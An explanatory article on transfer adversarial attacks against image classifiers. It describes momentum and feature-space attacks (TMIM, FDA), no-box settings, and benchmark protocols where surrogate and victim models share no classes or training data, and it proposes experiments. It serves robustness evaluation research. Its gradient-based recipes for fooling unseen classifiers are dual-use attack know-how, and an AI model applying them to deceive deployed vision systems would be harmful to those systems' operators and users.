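# Testing transfer attacks on image classifiers when the two models share no classes

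## Transfer attacks and the assumption in the usual test

An image classifier assigns an image one class, such as "goldfinch" or "fire truck", from a fixed list called its label space. Someone with access to a classifier's weights can usually find a small change to an image that makes the classifier return a wrong class but that a person would barely notice, if at all. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. Many adversarial examples that fool one classifier also fool others, and a transfer attack exploits this. The attacker computes the perturbation on a model they hold, the surrogate, and then submits the altered image to the victim, a model whose weights they cannot see.

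Researchers nearly always measure transfer attacks on a surrogate and a victim that learned the same classes from the same dataset. Fewer studies drop this condition, training the two models either on non-overlapping classes from one dataset or on two different datasets. These studies address a practical question, whether an attacker without the victim's training data can still succeed, and a more theoretical one, how general a weakness the attack exploits.

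### The size of the perturbation

A digital photograph stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. Most work on transfer limits the perturbation $\delta$ by its L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single number:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \epsilon .$$

The usual limit is $\epsilon = 16/255$, a fraction because papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, the limit is 16 steps, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may shift all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel image by the full 16 steps, about 6% of the range.

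The 16/255 limit was already in use at a competition that Google Brain ran for the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the organisers gave each batch of 100 images a limit drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and clipped any submitted image that exceeded it to fit. Later benchmarks mostly settled on 16/255.

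### Two goals and two scores

An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim returns any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the victim returns a target class the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder. In the 2017 competition, the best untargeted entry fooled the defending classifiers about 78% of the time and the best targeted entry about 40%. Kurakin and colleagues add that every targeted entry scored zero against at least one defence.

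Each goal has its own score. Take $N$ images $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, all of which the victim $v$ classifies correctly before the attack. Let $\delta_i$ be the perturbation for image $i$ and $t_i \ne y_i$ the target class. Then

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[v(x_i+\delta_i) \ne y_i\right], \qquad \text{targeted success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[v(x_i+\delta_i) = t_i\right],$$

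where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Every targeted success is also an error, so the second number can never exceed the first. Papers often report both for a targeted attack, since an image that misses the target class may still have thrown the victim off the right answer.

The victim must classify the original image correctly before the attack, because otherwise the error rate includes mistakes it would have made anyway.

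### Attacking the output layer

To compute a perturbation, the attacker chooses a quantity to raise or lower and finds which pixel changes will do so. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the quantity changes with each pixel value. Attacks differ mainly in the quantity they choose and in how they follow the gradient.

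An output-layer attack works on the surrogate's final prediction. Let $f(x)$ be the surrogate's list of class probabilities for image $x$. The cross-entropy to the target class $t$ is

$$H(f(x), t) = -\log f_t(x),$$

which is large when the surrogate gives $t$ a low probability and falls to zero as that probability approaches 1. The attack looks for the perturbation within the limit that makes this number smallest:

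$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} H(f(x+\delta), t).$$

The example that recurs in the work on disjoint classes is the targeted momentum iterative method, or TMIM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* and used to win both attack tracks of the competition. It starts from the clean image, $x_0 = x$, with an empty running total, $g_0 = 0$, and repeats two updates:

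$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x H(f(x_k),t)}{\lVert \nabla_x H(f(x_k),t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1}).$$

The first update rescales the current gradient to a standard size and adds it to the total of the earlier ones. The second moves every pixel value by the same small step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of the total. (The paper's targeted formula omits the gradient symbol in the numerator, which the untargeted formula a page earlier includes.) With 10 iterations and a limit of 16/255, the step is 1.6/255, so the image cannot leave the permitted range. The decay factor $\mu$ is usually 1, so the attack sums all the gradients so far.

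The running total is called the momentum, and it is meant to help the attack transfer. An attack that follows only the latest gradient soon fools the surrogate almost every time, but it tends to do so by exploiting quirks of that model. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. In their untargeted test, with one version of Google's Inception network as the surrogate and the next version as the victim, the iterative attack fooled the victim on 22.8% of images without momentum and 48.8% with it. An attack that took a single large step fooled the victim on 28.2%.

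### Attacking the features

A neural network makes its prediction through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. The numbers at a middle layer are the network's features for that image. A feature-space attack alters an image to make its features resemble those of the target class, and mostly relies on this to change the final prediction.

The standard example is the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), from *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020). Before the attack, the attacker picks a layer $\ell$ of the surrogate and a target class $t$, runs the surrogate's training images through the network up to that layer, and trains a small separate network to tell the features of class $t$ from those of all other classes. The surrogate's weights don't change. In the original version, this auxiliary model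 had two hidden layers of 200 units. It estimates $p(t \mid f_\ell(x))$, the probability that the layer's features $f_\ell(x)$ came from an image of class $t$. Each pair of layer and class needs its own model, which is why the first experiments covered 10 classes before the team extended them to all 1,000.

With the auxiliary model in place, the attack solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; p\left(t \mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\right) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_\ell(x+\delta) - f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}.$$

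The first term rewards features that look like class $t$. The second rewards distance from the clean image's features, measured as a fraction of their original size. (The 2020 paper uses the name FDA for the first term alone and FDA+fd for the pair, but later papers usually call the pair FDA.) The second term's weight $\eta$ was only one millionth, yet the term made a large difference. For attacks from a DenseNet-121 to a ResNet-50, two common network designs, Inkawhich and colleagues report a targeted success rate of 2.2% for TMIM, 18.1% for the first term alone and 30.9% for both. A plausible reason the second term had such a large effect is that momentum updates rescale each gradient. Once the auxiliary model is nearly certain of the target class, the first term's gradient becomes very small, so even a small second term can determine the direction of the update.

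The choice of layer affects transfer a good deal, and middle layers work better than the last ones. The best layer for a given surrogate seems to be the same for every victim, so an attacker can find it by testing attacks on a second model of their own.

A follow-up by the same group, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020), by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, extends FDA in two ways. One is to sum the objective over several layers; FDA(5) uses five. The other, which the paper marks "+xent", brings the output layer back in by subtracting the cross-entropy to the target class with a positive weight $\gamma$:

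$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; p\left(t \mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\right) + \eta\, \frac{\lVert f_\ell(x+\delta) - f_\ell(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_\ell(x)\rVert_2} - \gamma\, H(f(x+\delta), t).$$

In plain FDA, the auxiliary models' class probabilities at the best layer correlate only weakly with the surrogate's final class probabilities, so an image could look like the target class halfway through the surrogate but not be classified as that class at the end. The extra term was added so that the attack aims for the target class at both points. The table shows results for attacks from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121, both trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each row averages 75,000 attacks at 16/255 with 10 iterations.

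| Attack | Error rate (%) | Targeted success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TMIM | 44.7 | 3.0 |
| FDA(1) | 90.3 | 19.4 |
| FDA(1)+xent | 84.4 | 40.3 |
| FDA(5) | 94.2 | 38.6 |
| FDA(5)+xent | 90.9 | 57.9 |

The +xent term doubles the targeted success rate of single-layer FDA but lowers its error rate by about six points. It also ties the attack more closely to the surrogate's class boundaries, which is harmless as long as the victim has the same classes. The comparison with TMIM is a little uneven, since FDA uses the surrogate's training images as well as its weights, but this extra information hardly explains the gap between 3% and 58%.

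### The usual test

All the results so far come from shared-label tests, in which the surrogate and victim are trained on the same dataset with the same classes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), by Wang, Ge and colleagues, is the clearest example of how these tests are now done. It reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and reruns them under one protocol, because new attacks had often been compared with weak baselines. Under equal conditions, several of the new attacks did no better than older ones.

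The protocol uses 1,000 images, each with a true label and a target label. The images are called "ImageNet-compatible", a term from the 2017 competition. Its organisers collected photographs that were not in any public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. The surrogate is a ResNet-50 unless the attack requires something else. The victims are three other convolutional networks (the older family of image models), four vision transformers (a newer design) and five defences, including a classifier trained with adversarial examples. The perturbation limit is 16/255 and the step size is 1.6/255. Untargeted attacks run for 10 iterations and targeted attacks for 300, and this difference can change which attack performs best.

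Under this protocol, the untargeted version of Dong and colleagues' attack, using momentum alone, fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.9% of images, a VGG-16 (another convolutional network) on 57.9% and the plain vision transformer, ViT, on 14.5%. The benchmark is good at showing such differences. A perturbation may work on networks built much like the surrogate and fail on a different design.

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues define success as misclassification, and their formula doesn't require the victim to have classified the image correctly before the attack. Against the adversarially trained classifier, every gradient-based attack in their comparison scores between 39% and 50%, including one that reaches only 7.5% on ViT. Most of that 39% probably comes from images this classifier gets wrong even without an attack. The benchmark's averages also include the surrogate itself. A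 targeted attack called SU has an average success rate of 10.8%, but this includes a score of 100% on the surrogate, and the average over the actual victims is 3.4%.

### What the usual test holds fixed

Every victim model in this benchmark classifies images into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the surrogate. The test varies the architecture and, to some extent, the defences, but keeps the data and classes fixed. "Transferability" in such a test therefore means transfer from one architecture to another among models that learned the same task.

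Some papers state this condition. In the first FDA paper, Inkawhich and colleagues give the attacker the victim's task and the ImageNet training set, and the competition report describes an attacker who trains on the victim's dataset or another drawn from the same distribution. More often, papers don't mention the condition, because the easiest way to run a transfer experiment is to download several pretrained ImageNet models and use one to attack another. In their multi-layer paper, Inkawhich and colleagues call the condition "often overlooked (but critical)". They point out that the owner of a real system may withhold the training data for commercial, security or privacy reasons, so that the attacker can't download or train a matching model.

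Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) state the objection most fully in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, a paper on attacks between models that have no class in common. They argue that researchers test transfer almost exclusively between models from the same benchmark dataset, while attackers outside the laboratory may have no access to the victim's data. The published success rates have therefore "likely" overstated what such attackers can do.

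The formulas above show that both targeted attacks depend on shared classes. TMIM lowers $H(f(x+\delta),t)$, which exists only if the surrogate has an output for class $t$. FDA needs an auxiliary model of class $t$, which the attacker trains on labelled images of $t$ from the surrogate's dataset. If the victim has a "snake" class and the surrogate doesn't, neither attack can be run as written with "snake" as the target. An untargeted attack doesn't need a target class, but it may also gain from shared data. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to the similar decision boundaries that different models learn around an image. A decision boundary is where a classifier's answer switches from one class to another. There is much more reason to expect similar boundaries from two models that sort the same photographs into the same 1,000 classes than from one that separates dog breeds and another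 that separates vehicles.

The 2021 paper argues in its introduction that the usual test inflates the numbers, but it doesn't measure by how much, because it has no matched pair of experiments that differ only in whether the models share data. The group's earlier multi-layer paper did find lower success in one comparison of roughly that kind. Whether the usual test is unrealistic also depends on the victim. If a company deploys a public ImageNet model unchanged, the attacker has exactly the conditions of the shared-label test.

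According to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), existing evaluations understate transfer attacks because they use only undefended surrogates. Letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate multiplied the expected loss of victim accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and by 2.15 on ImageNet. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that untargeted transfer at 16/255, which it calls the "commonly used protocol", can overstate transferability because a lucky choice of surrogate is enough to produce a high score. Neither effect is related to whether the two models share training data.

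The review by Wang and colleagues shows how little the objection has changed standard practice. In a section on neglected issues, they ask researchers to compare attacks within their own category, use up-to-date model weights, save adversarial examples as real image files before testing them, and report how much computation the attacks use. They end the section by calling for stronger defences, broader targeted settings and "more complex and realistic scenarios". They do not list differing training data among the issues. One short paragraph later in the review describes a few methods for transfer across datasets, but the benchmark includes no measurements of them.

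## Deciding what the two models may share

"Different training data" can mean several things. The designer of a transfer test can withhold from the attacker the victim's training images, its class names, the concepts those classes stand for, how specific the classes are (their granularity), or the victim's outputs on images the attacker submits. Withholding one of these usually leaves the attacker with access to the others.

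A surrogate and a victim can both have a class called "bird" without sharing any training photographs or species. For example, the surrogate might learn the class from photographs of bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, and the victim from house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. Because the class name is the same, an attacker who wants the victim to output "bird" can target the surrogate's own "bird" output. The models also share the concept and the granularity, since both group many species into one class. A different surrogate might learn "robin" and "chickadee" as separate classes from the same photographs that the victim was trained to label "bird". That surrogate would share images with the victim, but its class names and granularity would differ.

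### Images, names, concepts and granularity

The mildest way to withhold images from the attacker is to split one dataset at random. The attacker does not get the photographs used to train the target model, but still gets photographs that share their typical features and reflect the labelling habits of whoever built the dataset.

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) collected one set of photographs through Bing and another through Google for each of three two-class tasks (bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women). In about 13,000 tests, they varied the source of the data, the architecture and the balance between the classes. Attacks did worse when the two models differed in any of the three. Architecture seems to have mattered most, since attacks did better on a victim with the same architecture and photographs from the other search engine than on one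 with the same photographs and a different architecture. The procedure removes duplicates within each dataset but does not compare the Bing set with the Google set, so some photographs may be in both.

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to models that detect faked media. It keeps the classes balanced and tests every combination of same or different dataset and same or different architecture. Testers can then tell whether the change of dataset or of architecture caused a drop in success.

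Withholding class names is easiest but least informative, since renaming "bird" to "class 7" changes only the name. Withholding concepts is much harder, because two models with no class in common may both have learned a good deal about dogs. Later tests, such as the Disjoint ImageNet Subsets and a division of ImageNet into 200 and 800 classes, give the two models separate classes, but one model's classes can still be related to the other's.

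*Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) measures granularity by the number of classes in the label set. This works well only when two label sets cover the same images. Otherwise, 15 dog breeds and 15 broad categories of animals and vehicles would count as equally granular.

### The victim's answers

The tester separately chooses what output the attacker may get by querying the victim model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on models the attacker can't inspect, distinguishes attackers who get no output from those who get the predicted class, the scores of the few most likely classes, or the scores of all classes.

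Letting the attacker see the target model's answers to queries can make an attack much more successful. In their multi-layer paper, Inkawhich and colleagues let the attacker query a DenseNet-121 while refining a perturbation from a ResNet-50, with both models trained on full ImageNet. They tested FDA(5)+xent, the feature-space attack on five layers with an added cross-entropy term. Its targeted success rate rose from 57.9% without queries to 70.5% with 100 queries and 92.9% with 2,000. When the attack started from a TMIM perturbation instead, 2,000 queries raised the rate only from 3.0% to 14.9%.

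The attacker can use those queries to learn whether a perturbation is working. In their 2021 paper on models with no common class, Inkawhich and colleagues let the attacker submit only a small number of clean images, before the attack starts, and see the predicted class for each. The attacker can then learn which of the surrogate's classes the victim confuses with its own, but gets no feedback on any perturbation. A description of a test should therefore state what kind of image the attacker may submit as well as how many.

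### The no-box setting

In 2020, two groups studied attackers who get no answers from the victim model, under the name "no-box". Despite the name, the attackers in both studies have images from the victim's distribution.

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, define the setting by what the attacker has. The attacker knows a family of models that includes the victim, for example all networks of a given architecture, and can train a representative classifier from that family. They also have a reference dataset similar to the victim's training data, such as a sample from the same distribution. The attack itself trains two networks against each other. A generator $g$ takes an image $x$, its class $y$ and a random input $z$ and produces an altered image within the perturbation limit, while a classifier $f$ learns to label the altered images correctly:

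$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(g(x,y,z)),\, y\right)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier gets the class wrong. The classifier keeps adapting, so the generator can't succeed by exploiting the quirks of one fixed model.

Bose and colleagues withheld the victim's training images by splitting MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 into random parts of 10,000 images and attacking classifiers trained on one part with perturbations computed on another. On CIFAR-10, with two ResNet-18 models and a perturbation limit of about 8/255, their attack succeeded 87.0% of the time, against 56.8% for the momentum attack. The two models shared all ten classes, and their images came from the same distribution. The paper also uses the heading "NoBox" for a second experiment, in which the attacker has the victim's training data and only the architecture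 differs, so "no-box" doesn't always mean that the training images are separate.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, give the attacker far fewer images, at most 20 from two classes, including the image to be altered. A classifier trained on 20 images mostly memorises them, so Li and colleagues instead train an auto-encoder, a network that outputs an image, to turn every picture of a class into one chosen picture of that class, its prototype. The network can only do this if it learns what separates the two classes. The attacker perturbs the image to push the network's output away from the right prototype, then adjusts the perturbation to strengthen its effect at a middle layer.

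Against eight ImageNet classifiers, the strongest version of this attack cut average accuracy to 31.3%. Perturbations from a ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million images as those classifiers cut it to 36.3%, while perturbations from an ordinary classifier trained on 20 images cut it only to 81.3%. The perturbation limit was 0.1 (25.5/255), well above the usual 16/255. The advantage over the ResNet-50 is also less impressive than it looks, because the ResNet-50's perturbations seem to have been made with only the basic iterative attack, without the extra step at the middle layer.

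Both studies withhold the victim's answers and, at least in these experiments, its training images. The two models still share class names, concepts and data distribution, and Inkawhich and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that the models also share a label space. Their own test instead withholds the victim's classes and data but allows a few answers, so neither setting is simply harder than the other.

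Later papers use "no-box" in other ways, so the term is a poor substitute for a list of what the two models share. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) requires that the attacker have neither a surrogate nor a dataset to train one, and calls an earlier attempt no-box only "in a loose sense". *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacker knowledge, uses "NoBox" as another word for the transfer setting in general.

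### Surrogate, generator or both

Some attacks train a generator once to perturb any image, rather than computing a new perturbation for each one. The victim's training data can influence such an attack through the images the generator trains on and through the surrogate that scores its attempts. Alecci and colleagues mention earlier work in which perturbations computed on paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled models trained on ImageNet. In that work, the generator and the victim trained on different images, but if the surrogate was also trained on ImageNet, the victim's data still influenced the attack.

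Suya and colleagues sensibly classify an attack that uses a pretrained surrogate by the data the surrogate learned from, even if the attacker never sees those data. By that rule, a test of unrelated data must separate both the generator and the surrogate from the victim's data. A test that separates only the generator shows only whether it can learn a useful perturbation from unrelated pictures when the surrogate was trained on the victim's task. Bose and colleagues train the generator and its classifier together, so a test of their attack has to keep both on the attacker's side of the data split.

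The same goes for smaller parts of an attack, such as FDA's auxiliary models and its choice of layers. An attacker who chooses the layers by trying several on the victim uses the victim's answers. In their 2021 paper, Inkawhich and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers using only models trained on the surrogate's side of the split. In their multi-layer paper, however, they chose layers by attacking DenseNet-121 models that also appear among the victims, so some of the results benefit slightly from the victims' answers.

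### The Restricted-ImageNet experiment

The multi-layer paper by Inkawhich and colleagues includes an early experiment in which the two models share some of these things but not others. The group built three smaller datasets from ImageNet, called Restricted-ImageNet A, B and C. Sets A and B each group 73 ImageNet classes into 15 super-classes, nearly all of which merge five classes. Ten super-class names appear in both sets: fish, bird, lizard, snake, spider, dog, cat, insect, boat and car-truck. Set A adds turtle, big-game, glassware, train and fungus, while B adds crab, small-game, musical-instrument, computer and fruit. No ImageNet class is in both A and B, so they share no images. The "bird" example above comes from these two sets. Set C is larger, with 20 super-classes merged from 100 ImageNet classes.

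Sets A and B share no images, but their images of each shared class still have much in common. The class lists in the appendix to *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) often put close relatives in opposite sets. Set A's dogs include the collie and the malamute, and set B's include the Border collie and the Siberian husky. A ResNet-50 trained on A correctly classified 95.5% of A's test images from the ten shared classes and 81.5% of B's, although its training data included none of B's species or vehicle types. Across the four models trained on A or B, accuracy on the other set's shared classes ranged from 81% to 88%.

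All the attacks run from a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet-121, at 16/255 with 10 iterations. The experiment has three scenarios:

1. The models share most class names but no training images (A to B, and B to A).
2. The victim learned from a subset of the surrogate's data (full ImageNet to A or B).
3. The surrogate learned from a subset of the victim's data (A, B or C to full ImageNet).

The table gives targeted success rates, in percent, against the victim trained on B. The first column is the baseline, in which both models were trained on B.

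| Attack | Surrogate on B | Surrogate on A | Surrogate on full ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMIM | 21.4 | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| FDA(1) | 60.8 | 45.8 | 21.0 |
| FDA(1)+xent | 69.4 | 50.1 | 17.2 |
| FDA(5) | 75.4 | 61.9 | 45.5 |
| FDA(5)+xent | 78.5 | 63.1 | 36.3 |

#### Same names, different images

Replacing the surrogate trained on B with one trained on A lowers the success rate of FDA(5)+xent from 78.5% to 63.1%, about four fifths of its original value. The success rate of TMIM, which works only on the output layer, falls from 21.4% to 11.7%, a little over half. Against the victim trained on A, FDA(5)+xent drops from 77.8% to 56.2% and TMIM from 19.2% to 11.4%. Both attacks work better when the two models share training images, and TMIM loses a larger proportion of its success when they don't.

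TMIM's error rate rises instead. Against the victim trained on B, it is 33.5% from the surrogate trained on B and 37.8% from the surrogate trained on A, probably because of which images were attacked. Inkawhich and colleagues took them from the surrogate's validation set, so the attacks from A start from photographs of species the victim never trained on. The victim classified these correctly before the attack, as the test requires, but probably with less confidence, and less confident answers are easier to change. The two columns therefore differ in the attacked images as well as in the surrogate. If both attacks had started from the same photographs, targeted success might have fallen further.

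#### A surrogate with finer classes

The surrogate in the last column learned from all of B's training images, along with those of the other 927 ImageNet classes. With FDA(5)+xent it still reaches only 36.3%, against 63.1% for the surrogate trained on A, which saw none of B's images. Its best result, 45.5% with FDA(5) alone, is also well below 63.1%. This surrogate has 1,000 classes and the victim has 15, so granularity appears to matter as well as overlap.

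The comparison isn't perfectly matched. For the surrogates on A and B, the group searched again for the best layers and raised the weight of the +xent term tenfold, but the full-ImageNet surrogate used the settings from the shared-label tests. The attacks between A and B cover only the ten shared classes, with nine possible targets for each image, while the attacks from full ImageNet cover all 15 classes of B, with 14 possible targets. The five extra classes may be harder to reach as targets.

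TMIM is a useful check because it has no layers to choose and no +xent weight. About 42% of the attacks from full ImageNet start and end in shared classes, assuming that the filter for correctly classified images removes about the same share everywhere. If all of TMIM's successes had fallen within that 42%, its success rate there would have been $3.3/0.42$, or about 8%. That is still below the 11.7% from A, and far below the 21.4% from B on the same kind of image. So the extra classes can't explain the whole drop for TMIM. The same calculation for FDA(5)+xent gives an upper bound of about 86%, which is too loose to show whether the extra classes explain its drop. The case for granularity is therefore stronger for the output-layer attack than for the feature-space attack, although the feature-space figures stand out more.

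The result also shows a weakness in how Suya and colleagues grade the attacker's data. They classify its overlap with the victim's data as none, partial or complete, and count shared images and shared labels together. A to B and full ImageNet to B would both be "partial", yet one gives 63.1% and the other 36.3%.

#### A surrogate with coarser classes

In the third scenario, the victim has all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the surrogate has 15. FDA(5)+xent reaches a targeted success rate of 12.6% from A and 12.2% from B, compared with about 1% for TMIM. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that a model with an easier task learns less detailed features.

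The scoring is also strict. An attack aimed at set A's "dog" class succeeds only if the victim predicts one of the five breeds in that class, and ImageNet has more than a hundred others. A perturbation that made the victim classify a boat as a beagle would count as a failure, because the beagle belongs to set B. The 12.6% is therefore best read as a lower limit on how often the attack makes the victim predict the right kind of object.

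The error rates are much higher, 59.3% from A and 61.3% from B. This fits an idea in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), which proposes that an attacker can train a surrogate on coarse labels such as "positive" and "negative" and use it against a victim with fine labels such as "joy" and "love". If the altered sentence no longer counts as positive, it shouldn't count as joy either. This argument covers untargeted attacks, but it offers no way to choose which fine label the victim will return. The surrogates on A and B do badly at such targeted attacks.

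FDA(5)+xent reaches 23.9% from set C, nearly double the result from A, and the error rate climbs to 81.1%. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that the size of the surrogate's subset "matters greatly", but the sets also differ in how their classes are divided. Set C separates cats from big cats and beetles from butterflies, while A has one class for cats and one for insects. C's super-classes also tend to be narrower. Its five dog breeds are all retrievers, while A's range from a basset to a malamute, so an attack that pushes an image towards the middle of the class is more likely to be classified as a breed that counts. That could raise the targeted success rate but wouldn't explain the higher error rate. To isolate size, a designer would need subsets with different numbers of classes built by the same rule.

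### Why the output layer stops helping

The +xent term, which brings in the output layer, greatly improved the attack between two full-ImageNet models but made it worse from full ImageNet to B. The next table shows targeted success rates without and with the term for a wider range of pairs.

| Surrogate and victim | FDA(1), without → with +xent | FDA(5), without → with +xent |
|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet to full ImageNet | 19.4 → 40.3 | 38.6 → 57.9 |
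| B to B | 60.8 → 69.4 | 75.4 → 78.5 |
| A to B | 45.8 → 50.1 | 61.9 → 63.1 |
| A to full ImageNet | 6.9 → 7.9 | 12.2 → 12.6 |
| C to full ImageNet | 14.1 → 16.4 | 22.4 → 23.9 |
| Full ImageNet to B | 21.0 → 17.2 | 45.5 → 36.3 |
| Full ImageNet to A | 18.9 → 16.0 | 45.5 → 37.5 |

The first row and the last two use the same surrogate, layers and weight for the +xent term. That weight works well against a victim with 1,000 classes, so a poorly chosen weight probably doesn't explain why the term fails to help against A or B.

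Inkawhich and colleagues say the reversal is "likely because the decision boundary structure of the two models is sufficiently different" that the surrogate's boundaries are no longer relevant to the victim. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit every row. When the attack runs from A to full ImageNet, the boundaries of the 15-class and 1,000-class models differ just as much, yet the term still helps slightly. The term does harm only when the surrogate's classes are finer than the victim's.

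A more specific version of the explanation would account for this. To attack B's "bird" class from full ImageNet, the attacker picks one of its five species at random, say the robin, and aims for that. Write $z_j$ for the surrogate's raw score for class $j$, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The cross-entropy changes with each score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H(f(x),t)}{\partial z_j} = f_j(x) - \mathbb{1}[j=t].$$

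Lowering $H$ therefore raises the robin's score and lowers the score of every other class in proportion to its current probability. Once the image looks like a bird, much of the remaining probability may sit with chickadees and house finches, so the term mostly lowers their scores. The victim would have labeled any of these "bird", so lowering their scores doesn't help the attack and can even hurt it. A coarse surrogate doesn't cause the same problem. Its boundary between dogs and cats still separates classes for a victim with 1,000 classes, even though the surrogate can't identify the breed.

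The cheapest test would change only the extra term. Let $G$ be the group of ImageNet classes that make up the victim's "bird" class. The attacker could replace the cross-entropy to one species with

$$H_G(f(x)) = -\log \sum_{c \in G} f_c(x),$$

which falls when the surrogate becomes more confident that the image shows any of the five. If fine distinctions within the group do the damage, the loss from +xent should shrink or disappear. If it stays, the trouble more likely lies in the boundaries between birds and the hundreds of ImageNet classes outside set B.

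A second test would train two surrogates on the same set B images, one with the 15 merged labels and one with the 73 original ImageNet labels. Both would attack the 15-class victim, with layers and weights tuned equally well for each. Since only the number of labels differs, this would also show more clearly whether granularity explains the low success rates from full ImageNet. If the +xent term hurts the 73-label surrogate and helps the 15-label one, fine labels are enough to cause the reversal. If it helps both, the 927 other classes become the most likely cause.

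The victim needs no new training. One can take the full-ImageNet DenseNet-121, sum its probabilities within each of B's super-classes, and treat the super-class with the largest total as its answer. This victim learned fine boundaries but gives coarse answers. If +xent helps against it, the reversal depends on the boundaries the victim learned. If +xent hurts, coarse answers are enough to produce the reversal.

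## Building a class split and setting its difficulty

A tester can split one dataset's classes into two groups and train the surrogate on one and the victim on the other, so that the models share no classes. Inkawhich and colleagues did this in 2021 with the Disjoint ImageNet Subsets (DINS), which come in two versions. In Test 1, many classes in one group are related to classes in the other, such as house cats and big cats. The researchers designed Test 2, which has fewer such pairs, to be harder for the attacker.

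### Construction

The construction has five steps:

1. Merge ImageNet classes into 30 super-classes of five classes each, using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific.
2. Divide the super-classes into group A and group B, with 15 in each.
3. Train two surrogates on group A, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121.
4. Train six victims on group B: ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-169, VGG-19, MobileNetV2 and ResNeXt-50.
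5. Check each model's accuracy on validation images from its own group, and attack only images that the victim classifies correctly.

WordNet shows which classes are related but not which five to merge. For example, ImageNet has eight kinds of wild cat, and the "big-cat" super-class uses the cougar, lynx, snow leopard, jaguar and tiger, leaving out the leopard, lion and cheetah. DINS has 30 super-classes of five classes each, so it uses 150 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The training sets are almost balanced because every super-class has five members and each ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images. This gives about $1300 \times 5 \times 30 = 195{,}000$ images in all, half for each group.

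All the models need to start from random weights. If a tester started from a network already trained on full ImageNet, which is the usual shortcut, both models would have learned from both groups of classes, and the split would do little to separate their training.

The images to be attacked must come from group B, because the victim has no correct answer for an image from group A. The surrogate therefore computes perturbations for kinds of images it never trained on. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, which gives 250 per super-class. For a given target class, the attacker starts from images of the other 14 super-classes, so $14 \times 250 = 3{,}500$ are eligible. The victims are about 95% accurate, so each classifies about 3,300 of these correctly, and only those are used. The final set differs slightly between victims because they make different mistakes.

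Accuracy ranges from 92.0% for the ResNet-50 surrogate in Test 2 to 96.8% for the DenseNet-169 victim in Test 1, so if an attack fails, the reason is not that the surrogate never learned its own classes properly.

### The two difficulty levels

The table gives the full class lists. The family names in the first column are a rough grouping that the 2021 paper does not use.

| Family | Test 1, group A | Test 1, group B | Test 2, group A | Test 2, group B |
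|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | hound, spaniel | terrier, retriever | hound, spaniel, terrier, retriever | none |
| Cats | house-cat | big-cat | none | house-cat, big-cat |
| Reptiles | lizard, turtle | snake | turtle | lizard, snake |
| Arthropods | spider, insect | beetle, butterfly, crab | insect, beetle, butterfly, crab | spider |
| Vehicles | boat, small-vehicle | train, large-vehicle | boat, train | small-vehicle, large-vehicle |
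| Other animals | fish, bird, mustelids | big-game, monkey | monkey | fish, bird, mustelids, big-game |
| Everything else | drinkware, fruit, instrument | clothing, computer, fungus, sports-ball | drinkware, fruit, instrument | clothing, computer, fungus, sports-ball |

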